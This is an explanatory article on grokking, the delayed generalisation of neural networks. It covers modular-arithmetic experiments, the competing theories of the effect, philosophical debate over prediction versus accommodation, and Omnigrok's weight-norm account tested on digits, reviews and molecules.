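# Grokking effects predicted by theory before they were observed

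## What grokking is, and what was known before the theories

Grokking is a pattern in neural network training. A network reaches near-perfect accuracy on its training data early, keeps failing on new data for a long time, and then becomes accurate on new data too, although nothing about the training has changed. A team at OpenAI described it in a 2021 workshop paper and took the name from a verb that the novelist Robert Heinlein coined for understanding something very thoroughly. Most practitioners would have stopped such a run early, because a network that fits its training data but does badly on new data seems to have finished learning. By September 2023 researchers had offered at least five different explanations of the late jump in accuracy, and some of these implied effects that nobody had reported. How much such a prediction counts depends partly on what researchers already knew when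 they made it. They knew a good deal about grokking from the start, because the first paper reported many measurements.

### A network that learns to add

The standard test task is modular addition, which means finding the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number p. Clock arithmetic is the case p = 12, where 11 + 2 gives 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, on this task with p = 113. Since a and b each run from 0 to 112, there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. They used 30% of these, about 3,830, as training data. The other 8,900 or so were test data, kept out of training to check whether the network generalises, meaning that it has found a rule that works beyond its examples. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol,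 so the input doesn't show that 5 comes after 4.

A network is in effect a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which start out random. It is trained by gradient descent, in which the computer calculates at each step how wrong the network's answers on the training data are and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The optimiser is the exact rule for these shifts. Most early grokking experiments used Adam or its variant AdamW, which set the size of the shift separately for each weight.

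Accuracy is the share of sums the network gets right; guessing at random among 113 answers scores just under 1%. Training reduces a different quantity, the loss. The network assigns a probability to each of the 113 answers, and the usual loss (cross-entropy) is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one, averaged over the sums. Equal probabilities for all answers give a loss of ln 113, about 4.7, and near certainty in the right answer brings the loss close to 0. The loss can therefore keep falling long after training accuracy has reached 100%, as the probability of an answer that is already right rises from 60% to 99.9%, and the weights keep changing as it falls. On test data, the loss can also rise far above 4.7 while accuracy stays at chance, because near certainty in a wrong answer gives a much higher loss than equal probabilities do.

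A network overfits when it does well on its training data and badly on test data. The small transformer has many more weights than there are training sums, so it has room to store the answers one by one, like a lookup table. The usual remedies force the network to be simpler, as Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues explain in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (2023), and one of them is to keep the weights small. Three terms for the size of weights come up constantly in the theories of grokking:

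- The *weight norm* is the overall size of the parameters, the square root of the sum of their squares. A network with only two weights, 3 and 4, would have a weight norm of 5.
- *Weight decay* is a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights, with a strength written λ. Nanda and colleagues used λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, which together take a thousandth off every weight at every step. A weight that had stopped helping to reduce the loss would halve in about 700 steps.
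- The *initialisation scale* α is the factor by which an experimenter multiplies the standard starting weights before training. Setting α = 2 doubles every starting weight, and so doubles the weight norm.

In Nanda and colleagues' runs, training accuracy quickly reached 100% while test accuracy stayed low and test loss stayed high. Test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 passes through the training data. The grokking delay is the number of training steps between fitting the training data and generalising. All five runs, each from a different random start, showed this delay.

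Grokking depends on training settings such as weight decay, though. Pearce and colleagues trained over a thousand small networks on an even simpler task, deciding whether the number of 1s among the first three of thirty binary digits is odd. With too little weight decay, the networks never stopped overfitting. Increasing it produced grokking, and increasing it further made training and test loss fall together, without the delay. With too much, the networks learned nothing.

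### The discovery

OpenAI researchers discovered grokking by accident, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*. They were training a small network on addition modulo 97, and it had overfitted in the usual way. The person responsible for the run then went on vacation and forgot to stop it. Automatic tests later showed that the network was answering unseen sums correctly.

In *Grokking*, the public version of the workshop paper, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) studied the accident systematically. They used about a dozen operations that combine two symbols into a third: addition, subtraction and division modulo 97, several polynomials modulo 97, and the composition of permutations of five objects (the group S₅). Each operation can be written as a table, and the network trained on some of the entries and had to predict the rest. The network was a two-layer transformer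 with about 400,000 parameters, not counting those that encode the symbols.

Their best-known curve comes from division modulo 97 with half the table as training data. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but test accuracy barely rose before 100,000 steps and took close to a million to reach the same level. In the same run, test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall. By that measure, the network kept getting worse at the task for tens of thousands of steps after it had fitted its training data.

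### What the first paper had already measured

The delay grows steeply as the training data shrink. For S₅, with between 25% and 30% of the table as training data, Power and colleagues found that removing one percentage point of data raised the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50%. Compounded over those five points, this makes the median time about five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training data stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and tended to fall slightly with less data. Final test accuracy still reached 100% over a range of training-set sizes. With plenty of data, the training and test curves ran close together and the delay mostly disappeared.

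Below a certain training set size, the networks did not generalise within the time allowed. Most runs stopped at 100,000 steps, and because the delay grew by half with every percentage point of data removed, a run that would never generalise could not be distinguished from one that needed ten times longer. According to several later theories, a critical amount of data exists. The first paper's curves suggested this but did not establish it.

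On S₅, Power and colleagues compared weight decay with random noise in the updates, dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) and changes of learning rate, all with the same budget of steps. Weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most of the alternatives. Pulling the weights towards their starting values also helped, but pulling them towards zero worked better. The team concluded that weight decay helps partly, but not only, because small weights suit these tasks. They tested only λ = 1 against no decay, so a theory that gives a formula for how the delay changes with λ goes beyond what they had measured, while one that only implies that weight decay encourages generalisation does not.

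The third regularity is that grokking can occur without weight decay. The famous division run used none, as an appendix to the paper reports. The team switched it off to show how late generalisation can begin. Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, got the same result on modular division without weight decay. Training accuracy was high around step 300, but test accuracy did not improve until after step 100,000. Nanda and colleagues, however, saw no grokking without some form of regularisation (any device, weight decay included, that discourages overfitting). Their network had one layer instead of two, the task was addition instead of division, and each step used all the training data instead of a small batch. The results therefore need not conflict, though it is hard to say which difference is responsible. The division run, from the paper that named grokking,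 is still a counterexample to any theory in which only weight decay can drive it.

Some smaller findings also predate the theories, so they can't count as new predictions. When the team plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition, the numbers formed a ring in which each step adds 8. This structure was clearer in networks trained with weight decay. The team also labelled some training examples with wrong answers. Up to about 1,000 of these did little harm to generalisation, while training accuracy still reached 100%, so a network can store exceptions and follow the rule at the same time. Among networks trained on S₅, those with higher test accuracy tended to sit in flatter regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights matter less (a rank correlation of about −0.8 between sharpness and accuracy). The team guessed that noise in training pushes networks towards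 such regions.

All of this came from algebraic tables, and in every experiment the training set stayed the same from the first step to the last.

### Five families of explanation

The first explanation after the paper's public release came the same month, in Millidge's *Grokking Grokking* (2022), a blog post whose author calls it mostly speculative. It proposes that a network that has fitted its data drifts at random among the many weight settings with zero training loss until it reaches a region that generalises. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, attribute grokking to slow representation learning. The network generalises once its internal representations of the numbers form an orderly arrangement, such as a circle for modular addition, and with some settings this takes longer than fitting the examples. Thilak and colleagues attribute grokking to the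 optimiser, which late in training goes through repeated bursts of instability, or "slingshots", in which the last layer's weights grow fast, the training loss spikes, and test accuracy often jumps. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, argue that grokking happens when weights start too large and shrink slowly to the size at which solutions generalise. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that a memorising and a generalising mechanism compete, and that weight decay gradually favours the generalising one because it needs smaller weights for the same output.

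These explanations are less exclusive than they sound. *Omnigrok* shares all three of its authors with the paper on representation learning, and it uses representations to explain why grokking is so much more dramatic in arithmetic than elsewhere. Slingshots might have the same effect as weight decay in runs that don't use it. Thilak and colleagues have decent evidence that slingshots and grokking are linked, at least in their own setting. When they raised ε, a small constant in Adam that damps the updates once gradients become tiny, both disappeared. Another possible cause, suggested in later work, is that the network stops behaving almost like a linear model with fixed features and starts learning new ones. In August 2026, *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* still reported that nobody had proposed a unified explanation.

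### Where researchers have reported grokking

*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) lists cases of grokking in modular arithmetic, parity problems, cellular automata, handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, although the last three needed unusual settings. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that grokking can also occur without a neural network. Ridge regression, a linear method with weight decay, can fit its training data early, fail on new data for a long time and then succeed. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) quantifies grokking without weight decay in another simple statistical setting. Language-model pretraining is a harder case, because the model sees its text roughly once and there is no natural test set. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion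 parameters. They reported "local" grokking, in which the loss on different groups of training texts levelled off at different times and accuracy on related benchmark questions rose only later. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that this method fine-tunes each checkpoint before testing it, which makes it unclear whether pretraining alone produced the delay, and that it defines grokking by training loss without a held-out set. They trained models of 35 to 130 million parameters and tested whether the models could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. For five of the six grammatical patterns that qualified for the test, accuracy reached 80% earlier on examples whose key phrase had occurred word for word in the training text than on the rest. Random splits of the same sizes rarely gave so large a lag,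 but they do not rule out that the examples with matching phrases were simply easier, since those phrases probably use words that are more common. The 80% threshold is also much lower than the near-perfect training accuracy of the original experiments, so "analogue" seems about the right word for the result.

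## When a successful prediction supports a theory

Every theory of grokking fits the late jump in test accuracy, because researchers built it to explain that jump. Philosophers have argued for almost two centuries about how strongly such a fit supports a theory compared with a correct prediction of something new. *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), Eric Barnes's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, begins its account of the debate with William Whewell and John Stuart Mill. Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result can't have done so by chance, and so must be true. Mill thought such predictions should impress only "the ignorant vulgar".

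*Accommodation* means building or adjusting a theory to fit a known result. Predictivists hold that a result supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if the theory accommodated it. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, illustrate this intuition with three scientists. The first derives a new result from her theory and confirms it by experiment. The second collects the evidence first and alters her theory to fit it. The third secretly does the same as the second, then announces the result as a prediction and "confirms" it by repeating the experiment. Most people feel that the third scientist has cheated. But if accommodation were just as good as prediction, her lie would not affect how strongly the result supports her theory.

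### Risk and novelty

Karl Popper wanted to separate science from theories such as Freud's psychoanalysis, which he thought supporters could adjust afterwards to explain anything. He wrote in 1963 that confirmations should count only "if they are the result of risky predictions". A *risky prediction* is one that would probably have failed if the theory were false. Popper thought that scientists may tentatively accept a theory that has survived such a test, but not that success makes the theory more probable. Critics doubt that these two views are consistent.

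Imre Lakatos applied the idea to whole series of theories. In his account, scientists keep the core of a research programme and adjust the assumptions around it when results conflict with the theory. He accepted these changes as long as each new version also predicted some unexpected fact, and some of those predictions came true. Both he and Popper required *temporal novelty*, meaning that nobody had observed the result when the theory was stated.

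That makes the strength of the evidence depend on when the result was observed, which seems odd. In 1973, Elie Zahar proposed that a fact is novel if it was not part of the problem the theory was meant to solve. His proposal led to the idea of *use-novelty*. A result is use-novel if the theorist did not use it to build the theory, whether or not it was already known. John Worrall, an early defender of the idea along with Zahar, has developed it furthest. Two cases from physics show how a result can have one kind of novelty without the other.

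The first example is the bright spot behind a disc. Augustin Fresnel entered a wave theory of light in a French Academy of Sciences prize competition that was decided in 1819. Siméon Poisson, who was on the jury, showed that the theory implied something that looked absurd, a bright spot in the middle of a round disc's shadow. Every point on the disc's edge is equally far from the centre of the shadow, so waves passing the edge arrive there in step and reinforce one another. If light consisted of particles, as the rival theory held, the centre should be dark. François Arago, who was also on the jury, did the experiment and saw the spot. The prediction was temporally novel, at least for everyone involved, and very risky.

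It is less clear whether the spot persuaded anybody. The Académie des sciences recounts that the jury swung towards the wave theory and gave Fresnel the prize, but adds that some historians think later writers embellished the story. Douglas and Magnus point out that the jury had other good evidence. Once Fresnel had a value for the wavelength of his light, he could use his theory to predict very precisely where the light and dark fringes would fall around any arrangement of obstacles. Many exact matches on a familiar kind of effect may well deserve as much weight as one surprising spot.

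Mercury's orbit is the standard case of a result that was known before a theory but not used to build it. The point where the planet comes closest to the sun shifts slowly around the sun. Newton's theory, even with the pull of the other planets included, left about 43 seconds of arc per century of this shift unexplained. Astronomers had known of the discrepancy for decades when Einstein derived it from general relativity in 1915, and the theory has no adjustable number that he could have set to get 43. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, uses the case to argue that use-novelty is the better definition, since the success would hardly have been more impressive if astronomers had measured the orbit a year later. But Votsis (2013) notes in *Objectivity in confirmation* that historians have found two letters in which Einstein wrote that Mercury helped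 him choose between versions of the theory. Even the favourite example of use-novelty is therefore open to dispute, but it took private letters to show this, and few machine learning papers leave a comparable record of how their theories were developed.

### How a result changes the odds

Probability theory gives a way to say how much a result should count. By Bayes' rule, in the form that uses odds,

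odds after the result = odds before × (probability of the result under the theory ÷ its probability under the rivals).

Suppose the result has probability 0.9 under the theory and 0.1 under its rivals, a ratio of 9. A reader who gave the theory a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, should raise the odds to 9 to 4, or about 69%, if the result appears. If it fails to appear, the ratio is 0.1 to 0.9, and the odds drop to 1 to 36, which is under 3%. Popper's risk is that the same probabilities that make a success strong evidence for the theory also make a failure strong evidence against it.

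A result that a theory merely permits does not support it, because the theory gives no more reason to expect the result than its rivals do. If the theory and a rival both give the result a probability of 0.4, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The same is true if both make the result nearly certain. For example, the weight-norm account and the theory of competing circuits both imply that weight decay should help a network to generalise, so observing that it helps does not help decide between them.

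A successful prediction also supports a theory more when it is more exact. If a theory gives a probability of 0.9 to a particular 10-unit stretch of a 100-unit range, and its rivals treat every value in the range as equally likely, the rivals give that stretch a probability of 0.1. An answer in that stretch then multiplies the odds in favor of the theory by 9. If the theory had given the same probability to a single unit, a correct prediction would multiply the odds by 90. General relativity made this kind of exact prediction when it said that starlight passing the sun would bend by 1.75 seconds of arc.

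Nobody can calculate such probabilities for theories of grokking, so any number given for them is a rough judgement. The arithmetic is still useful because it shows what has to be judged.

### The reply that only logic matters

The formula does not include dates or what the theorist had read. John Maynard Keynes concluded in 1921 that the special virtue of prediction is "altogether imaginary". He argued that someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has other grounds for it, and that those grounds provide the support credited to prediction. If the hypothesis was only a lucky guess, proposing it before seeing the data adds no support.

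Votsis presses the point with two scientists in communities that have no contact. Both arrive at the same theory. One builds it from a first set of data and then predicts a second set, and the other does the reverse. If use-novelty matters, one of them must hold that the second set supports the theory better and the other that the first set does, although they have the same theory and the same data in front of them. Votsis takes this to show that support is a relation between a hypothesis and the evidence, and that biography has no place in it. (One repair is necessary. A result that everyone knows has a probability of 1, so on a literal reading of Bayes' rule it could never support anything. Colin Howson's answer is to use the probabilities one would assign without knowing the result.)

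The argument seems right, but it doesn't make accommodation as good as prediction, and Howson's own analysis explains why. Suppose a theory has one adjustable number with ten equally likely settings, each implying a different one of ten possible results, and its rivals give each result a probability of 0.1. After the experiment, the theorist picks the setting that fits. The tuned theory now gives the observed result a probability of 1, ten times what the rivals give it. But the tuned theory was only one of ten versions, so it started with a tenth of the probability of the whole theory. The factor of 10 only raises it to the probability the whole theory had before the experiment, so the idea behind it has gained no support. A theory with no adjustable number that had implied the result from the start would have gained the full factor of 10.

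Worrall's account of use-novelty is much the same. If a theorist needs data to set a free parameter, those data support the specific version of the theory only if one already accepts the general theory, and they give the general theory no support. His example is light from a sodium lamp. When the light passes through two slits, its wavelength can be calculated from the wave theory and the measured spacing of the fringes. Those fringes are then no evidence that light is a wave. But once the wavelength is fixed, the theory also predicts the fringes behind a single slit, and these do test it. For Worrall, support depends on whether the theorist needed the result to build the theory, and he denies in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* that the order in time matters. Votsis replies that the two isolated scientists are a problem for this version too, because either set of data could have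 fixed the parameter.

Theories of grokking have parameters of this sort. A theory might imply that there is a critical amount of training data without implying what that amount is. Measuring the amount in one series of runs is not evidence for the theory. But if the theory then implies what should happen in a different experiment with the same amount of data, the result of that experiment can be evidence for the theory.

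### Why the history is still worth knowing

If the adjustable parts of every theory were easy to see, one could ignore how it was developed. Most predictivists now hold only that a successful prediction is a sign of some other merit that is hard to see directly, but they disagree about which merit.

Patrick Maher imagines a man who recites the results of 99 coin tosses and adds that the next will be heads. We have no reason to trust his forecast if he watched the tosses first. But if he predicted all 99 in advance, it is far easier to believe that he has a reliable method than that he guessed correctly by luck, which had a chance of one in 2⁹⁹. Marc Lange changed the example so that heads and tails strictly alternate. A man who predicted the tosses now seems about as trustworthy as one who watched them, because anyone can see the pattern. This suggests that the prediction mattered in Maher's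 example only because it was evidence of a pattern that nobody could see.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is defective only when it fails to guard against overfitting, in which a curve with too many adjustable parameters follows the noise in the data. One guard is the Akaike criterion, which takes the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting curve gives to the data and subtracts the number of parameters. A curve with two parameters and a log-probability of −40 scores −42. One with seven parameters and a log-probability of −37 fits better but scores −44, so the simpler curve should do better on new data. When such scores are available, it no longer matters whether a theorist predicted the data or accommodated them. Without the scores, a theorist who accommodated the data may have overfitted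 them, and successful prediction gives some assurance against that.

Most explanations of grokking can't be scored by counting their free parameters. One example is the proposal that a network drifts about until it reaches a region that generalises. Douglas and Magnus argue that prediction is the main protection against fitting such theories too closely to known results. Test data serve the same purpose in machine learning. The known results serve as the theory's training set, and a theory could fit all of them as a lookup table does, without being able to predict new ones.

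Deborah Mayo argues that support for a hypothesis depends on how severely it was tested. A test is severe if the hypothesis would probably have failed it had it been false. A hypothesis can pass such a test even when it comes straight from the data. For example, the claim that a class's average exam score is 1,121 could hardly be wrong if it was calculated from every student's score. Searching for patterns is a less severe test because some correlations will appear by chance. Mayo cites a study that compared many features of infancy, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits and found several strong correlations. Among 100 unrelated pairs, about five would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

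The small networks used in grokking research take little compute to train and have many settings. A researcher who tries enough combinations of learning rate, weight decay and dataset size will probably find one where the test curve has the shape the theory predicts. This may be a fair way to show that an effect can occur, but it is weak evidence that the theory explains the effect, unless the theory also predicted those settings beforehand.

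Accommodating known facts can still support a theory. Mendeleev's periodic table is the textbook example of successful prediction because it left gaps for elements that chemists later discovered. But in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, Scerri and Worrall (2001) found that accommodations had played an equal role, the most important being that of argon. Argon had no place in the table, so chemists added a column for it. Douglas and Magnus observe that the column would have looked like a patch to save the table if nothing else had filled it, but neon and other gases soon did. Dellsén sees one advantage in accommodation, which is that nobody can have faked data to suit a theory that did not exist yet. That advantage matters less for grokking, since anyone with a modest computer can repeat most of the experiments.

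### Four questions for each prediction

The dispute is not settled, but the two sides agree on more than they seem to. Four questions cover most of what either side would want to know about a particular prediction.

1. Did the authors know the result when they formed the theory?
2. Did the theory entail the result, or only allow it?
3. What did rival theories lead one to expect?
4. How exact was the prediction?

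Whether the authors knew the result affects how far to trust the odds, though it does not enter them directly. Authors who knew the result may have made choices, perhaps without noticing, that fitted the theory to it. Publication dates help establish what they knew, but a team can have seen a result months before publishing it or the theory. For grokking, everything in the first paper, public by January 2022, counts as known.

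When a theory is stated in words, it is often hard to tell whether it entails a result or only allows it. The test is whether its authors would have had to give up part of it if the experiment had gone the other way. A theory that only allows a result is not necessarily a bad one, and Rohin Shah, a co-author of the circuit-efficiency paper, holds that partial theories may leave some questions unanswered. But such a result does not support the theory.

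How strongly a result supports a theory depends partly on what rival theories predict. Alan Musgrave even defined a novel prediction as one that does not follow from the best existing rival, regardless of when the result was first observed. This comparison is difficult for grokking because the researchers who proposed rival theories mostly never worked out what those theories imply for the experiment in question. One then has to ask what a well-informed researcher without the new theory would have expected, which is a matter of opinion. Exactness also matters, since "test accuracy will fall" is a weaker prediction than "it will fall suddenly below some amount of data", which is weaker than a prediction that gives the amount.

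### A satirical theory of grokking

In a 2025 conference paper, *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar criticize much of the work on grokking and similar phenomena for falling short of standards like these. Their other examples are double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as a network grows, and the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains a small one that could have learned just as well alone. In 2024, 389 papers accepted at three major conferences mentioned at least one of these topics. Jeffares and van der Schaar regard all three as edge cases that rarely cause problems for people training models for practical use. They argue that a narrow explanation of one such case may be no more useful than the solution to a puzzle, and they want researchers to use these cases to test broad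 theories of how networks learn.

One paper invents a theory to show how easy it is to explain a puzzling result afterwards. The theory rounds every parameter of a network to the nearest whole number and counts the primes. This count tracks test accuracy in a standard grokking run. In a double-descent experiment, the count averaged over ten random starts also tracks test performance, without using the test labels. An appendix explains that neither 0 nor 1 is prime, most parameters start close to 0, and some grow during training at about the time test accuracy rises. A count of the parameters that round to anything above 1 would presumably work as well. The paper notes that one could instead speculate that hidden symmetries in arithmetic data favour prime weights.

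The satire works because its theory fits two phenomena, more than some serious theories do, but is still not credible. Jeffares and van der Schaar devised the theory after seeing the curves, and the parameter sizes they measured explain the match without any role for primes. The obvious test would be to train networks with a penalty on prime parameters, but nobody would expect the results to offer the theory much support.

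The paper is less convincing as a complaint about grokking research in general. The only ad hoc explanation it works through in detail is the invented one, and its authors concede that their charge against the literature is ultimately subjective. They also treat being impractical and being ad hoc as the same fault. An explanation can be useless to people who build language models and still make risky, correct predictions about small networks, which would be good evidence that it is true of those networks. One question they suggest researchers ask is what an explanation predicts beyond the set-up it was devised for, and this question applies whether or not the goal is practical usefulness.

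### Preregistration and its limits

Jeffares and van der Schaar also briefly recommend preregistration as one of several practices to adopt from other sciences. A researcher who preregisters a study publicly records the hypothesis, the experiment and the planned analysis before collecting the data. For theories of grokking, this would largely establish what the researchers knew and when. It would also fix the network, the settings and the measure of success in advance, so that researchers could not choose the most favorable of many runs.

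One argument against requiring preregistration everywhere is that grokking itself was discovered by accident. There was no hypothesis to register, and a team that kept strictly to a registered plan would have ended the run on time, before grokking appeared. Exploratory work consists largely of changing the experiment in response to the last result, sometimes several times a day, so a plan written at the start would either be too vague to constrain the work or quickly become out of date. Douglas and Magnus also stress that known results guide scientists to new explanations, so accommodation, or fitting a theory to known results, is a normal stage in developing a theory.

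Registration is also less convincing when an experiment is quick to run. In a clinical trial, it shows that the prediction came before the result, because nobody can run the trial privately beforehand. But a small network may train in minutes, so a researcher could look at the outcome, register the "prediction" and then run the experiment again, like the dishonest scientist in Douglas and Magnus's example. Replication by another team with different settings is harder to fake and may take little more computation.

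Defenders can answer that preregistration allows exploration and only stops people from presenting it as a test. Jeffares and van der Schaar want journals and conferences to give more recognition to exploratory studies, so they can hardly mean that researchers should register everything. The sensible time to preregister is probably when exploration has produced a theory that implies something nobody has tried. Writing down the prediction then, with a date, takes a few minutes. Without such a record, readers usually have only the authors' word that the prediction came before the result.

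## Grokking on handwritten digits from oversized starting weights

For most of 2022, researchers had reported grokking only on small artificial tasks such as modular addition, so it was reasonable to suspect that the effect was specific to those tasks. In October of that year, Liu and colleagues reported in *Omnigrok* that they could produce it with handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules. Unlike the OpenAI team, which had found grokking on addition by accident, they were working from a theory, the weight-norm account, which implied that an ordinary network would grok on ordinary data if its weights started too large and it had few enough training examples.

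### The L and the U

The account rests on a measurement. Choose a number w and consider only the settings of the weights whose norm is exactly w. Among these, find the setting with the lowest training loss:

θ*(w) = the weights θ with norm w that give the lowest training loss.

Repeating the search for other values of w gives a training loss and a test loss for each θ*(w), and both are plotted against w. The search tries to reduce only the training loss, not the test loss.

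The computer takes an ordinary training step, then multiplies all the weights by the factor that restores their norm to w. Suppose w is 5 and a step leaves a two-weight network at 3.3 and 4.4, which has a norm of 5.5. Multiplying both weights by 5/5.5 brings them to 3 and 4, and training continues from there.

At very small norms, both losses are high because a network with tiny weights gives outputs close to zero whatever the input. In a three-layer network, halving every weight divides the output by about eight. As the norm w grows, the training loss falls until the network can fit every example, then stays near zero, so its curve is shaped like an L. The test loss falls to its lowest point at some norm w_c and then climbs again, forming a U. At large norms, the output can change steeply between one training example and the next, so training can find solutions that fit the examples but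 are very wrong between them. Liu and colleagues call their explanation the "LU mechanism" after the two shapes.

When a network starts well above w_c, gradient descent soon finds a nearby solution that fits the training data, at roughly the starting norm. The training loss is flat there, so it hardly pushes the weights towards a smaller norm. Weight decay does shrink them, but only by a tiny fraction at each step. The test loss stays high until the norm has come down to about w_c. The grokking delay is the time this takes, and in the account's formula it is inversely proportional to λ.

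If a network starts at or below w_c, its training and test losses fall together because both curves slope the same way on that side. The account therefore predicts that grokking should disappear when the starting weights have their standard size. Plentiful data should also remove the delay, because a network that fits 60,000 examples has much less room for error between them, so its test loss stays low even when its weights are large. A network that starts with oversized weights and has no weight decay, or anything that acts like it, should fit its training data and then stop changing.

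The U is surprising, though, because many networks use ReLU units, and any function such a network can compute at norm w_c it can also compute at any larger norm. ReLU units pass on positive signals unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, so multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number doesn't change any output. For example, a positive input comes out 12 times as large whether it passes through weights of 3 and 4 or weights of 12 and 1, but the norm of the first pair is 5 and that of the second is about 12.

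Readers raised this objection on the AI Alignment Forum, where Hobbhahn (2022) had described the theory in *Paper+Summary* a day after the paper appeared. One reply was that it doesn't matter whether different norms allow the same functions, as long as training held at different norms ends up at different functions. That seems a fair defence, but it changes what the U means. Good solutions exist at large norms too, and the right arm of the U shows only that the optimiser doesn't find them from where it starts. The theory is then about the paths training takes, and its claims could depend on the optimiser.

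### A thousand digits

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, 60,000 of them for training, each a grid of 28 × 28 grey pixels. Networks learn it so easily that it is a common first exercise for students, and training and test accuracy normally rise together. Liu and colleagues used only 1,000 training images and set the initialisation scale α above 1, to 9 in some runs.

The network had three layers, a width of 200 and about 199,000 adjustable weights, or roughly 200 for each of its 1,000 training images. Training used AdamW to reduce the squared error, the average squared difference between the network's ten outputs and their targets, which were 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the other nine. The network fitted the training images quickly, but its accuracy on new digits improved only much later.

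Multiplying the starting weights by nine makes the outputs about 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 times larger, because the signal passes through three sets of weights. The targets are still 0 and 1, so before training the network's outputs are random, as in any untrained network, and also far too large.

*Towards Understanding Grokking*, in which Liu and colleagues attribute grokking to slow representation learning, includes and extends the same experiment in its revised version. They varied the strength of weight decay and the last layer's learning rate. With little weight decay and a low learning rate, the network memorised the images and never generalised. More weight decay produced grokking, and still more removed the delay before generalisation. When both settings were high, the network could not fit its training images. The time to generalise also rose rapidly once the training set fell below a certain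 size, much as Power and colleagues had found for permutations.

That map uses a generous definition of success. A run needed 95% accuracy on new examples in the arithmetic experiments, but only 60% on MNIST. Guessing gets 10% of the digits right, so a network at 60% has clearly learned. Still, even simple classifiers trained in the ordinary way on 1,000 images usually get more than 80% of new digits right. The threshold probably had to be lower than for arithmetic, because no network easily reaches 95% from so few images, though the result is a weaker kind of grokking than the jump to near-perfect accuracy on modular addition.

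A reviewer of *Omnigrok* was concerned about its use of squared error, since classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with cross-entropy and saw the delay again, but with α = 100, which by the same arithmetic as before makes the starting outputs about a million times their usual size. The delay therefore does not depend on squared error, though ordinary training would not start from weights this large.

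The predictions of when grokking would not occur also held. With all the data and standard starting weights, training and test accuracy rise together, but this was a weak test because it was already familiar to people who trained networks on MNIST. Changing one condition at a time is more informative, and *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar, 2024) did this for the starting weights, using a two-class version of the task and a lower learning rate. It reproduced the late generalisation with large starting weights, but with standard weights the network found a solution that generalised in about 100 steps instead of 100,000, without grokking. A second team thus confirmed that the size of the starting weights makes the difference.

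### Film reviews and molecules

The task on the IMDb dataset is to tell whether a film review is favourable. Liu and colleagues trained an LSTM, a type of network that reads a text word by word, with α = 6. It fitted its training reviews by about step 100 and began to generalise at about step 1,000, a tenfold delay compared with nearly a thousandfold in the famous division run.

QM9 is a database of small molecules with calculated physical properties. The network predicts a quantity, so classification accuracy doesn't apply, and the analogue of grokking is a late drop in test loss. With α = 3, the drop came near step 10,000.

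The QM9 molecule run used no weight decay, but the account so far relies on weight decay to bring a network from its large starting norm down to w_c. If nothing shrinks the weights, the network should stay on the flat part of the L. Defenders of the theory can answer that training often tends mildly toward smaller weights anyway, for instance because of the noise from small batches. That may be true, but it is an extra assumption. The basic account allows a late drop without weight decay but does not imply one, so the QM9 run supports the claim about starting weights more than the claim about what happens afterwards.

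Liu and colleagues attribute the dramatic grokking seen in arithmetic to representation learning. The symbols in modular addition are arbitrary, so a network that has only memorised its sums has no basis for answering new ones and stays near chance on them. Two handwritten threes, by contrast, share many dark pixels before any learning, so a network that has memorised 1,000 digits can get some new ones right because they look like the old ones. The gap between the L and the U is therefore narrower for images than for arithmetic, where it closes only when the network has also found a useful arrangement of the symbols.

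This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory less unified. If arithmetic needs an additional process to account for most of the effect, grokking on digits and grokking on arithmetic may be two related phenomena instead of one. One forum reader who was otherwise impressed by the paper doubted the claim about representations.

### Removing the delay from arithmetic

If oversized weights cause grokking, keeping the weights at the right size should prevent it, even on arithmetic, the task that made grokking famous. When Liu and colleagues trained a network on arithmetic with the weight norm fixed at 0.8 times its standard starting value, the delay in generalization almost disappeared. They fixed the norm by rescaling the weights after every step, as they had when measuring the two curves.

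Plentiful data and dropout were already known to have the same effect. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu and colleagues had trained a transformer on addition modulo 53 with a high dropout rate, and it generalised in under 1,000 steps. *Omnigrok* adds the finding that controlling the norm is enough by itself. The norm-control experiment is also a more direct test than the one with digits, because it interferes with the supposed cause in a case where grokking already occurs.

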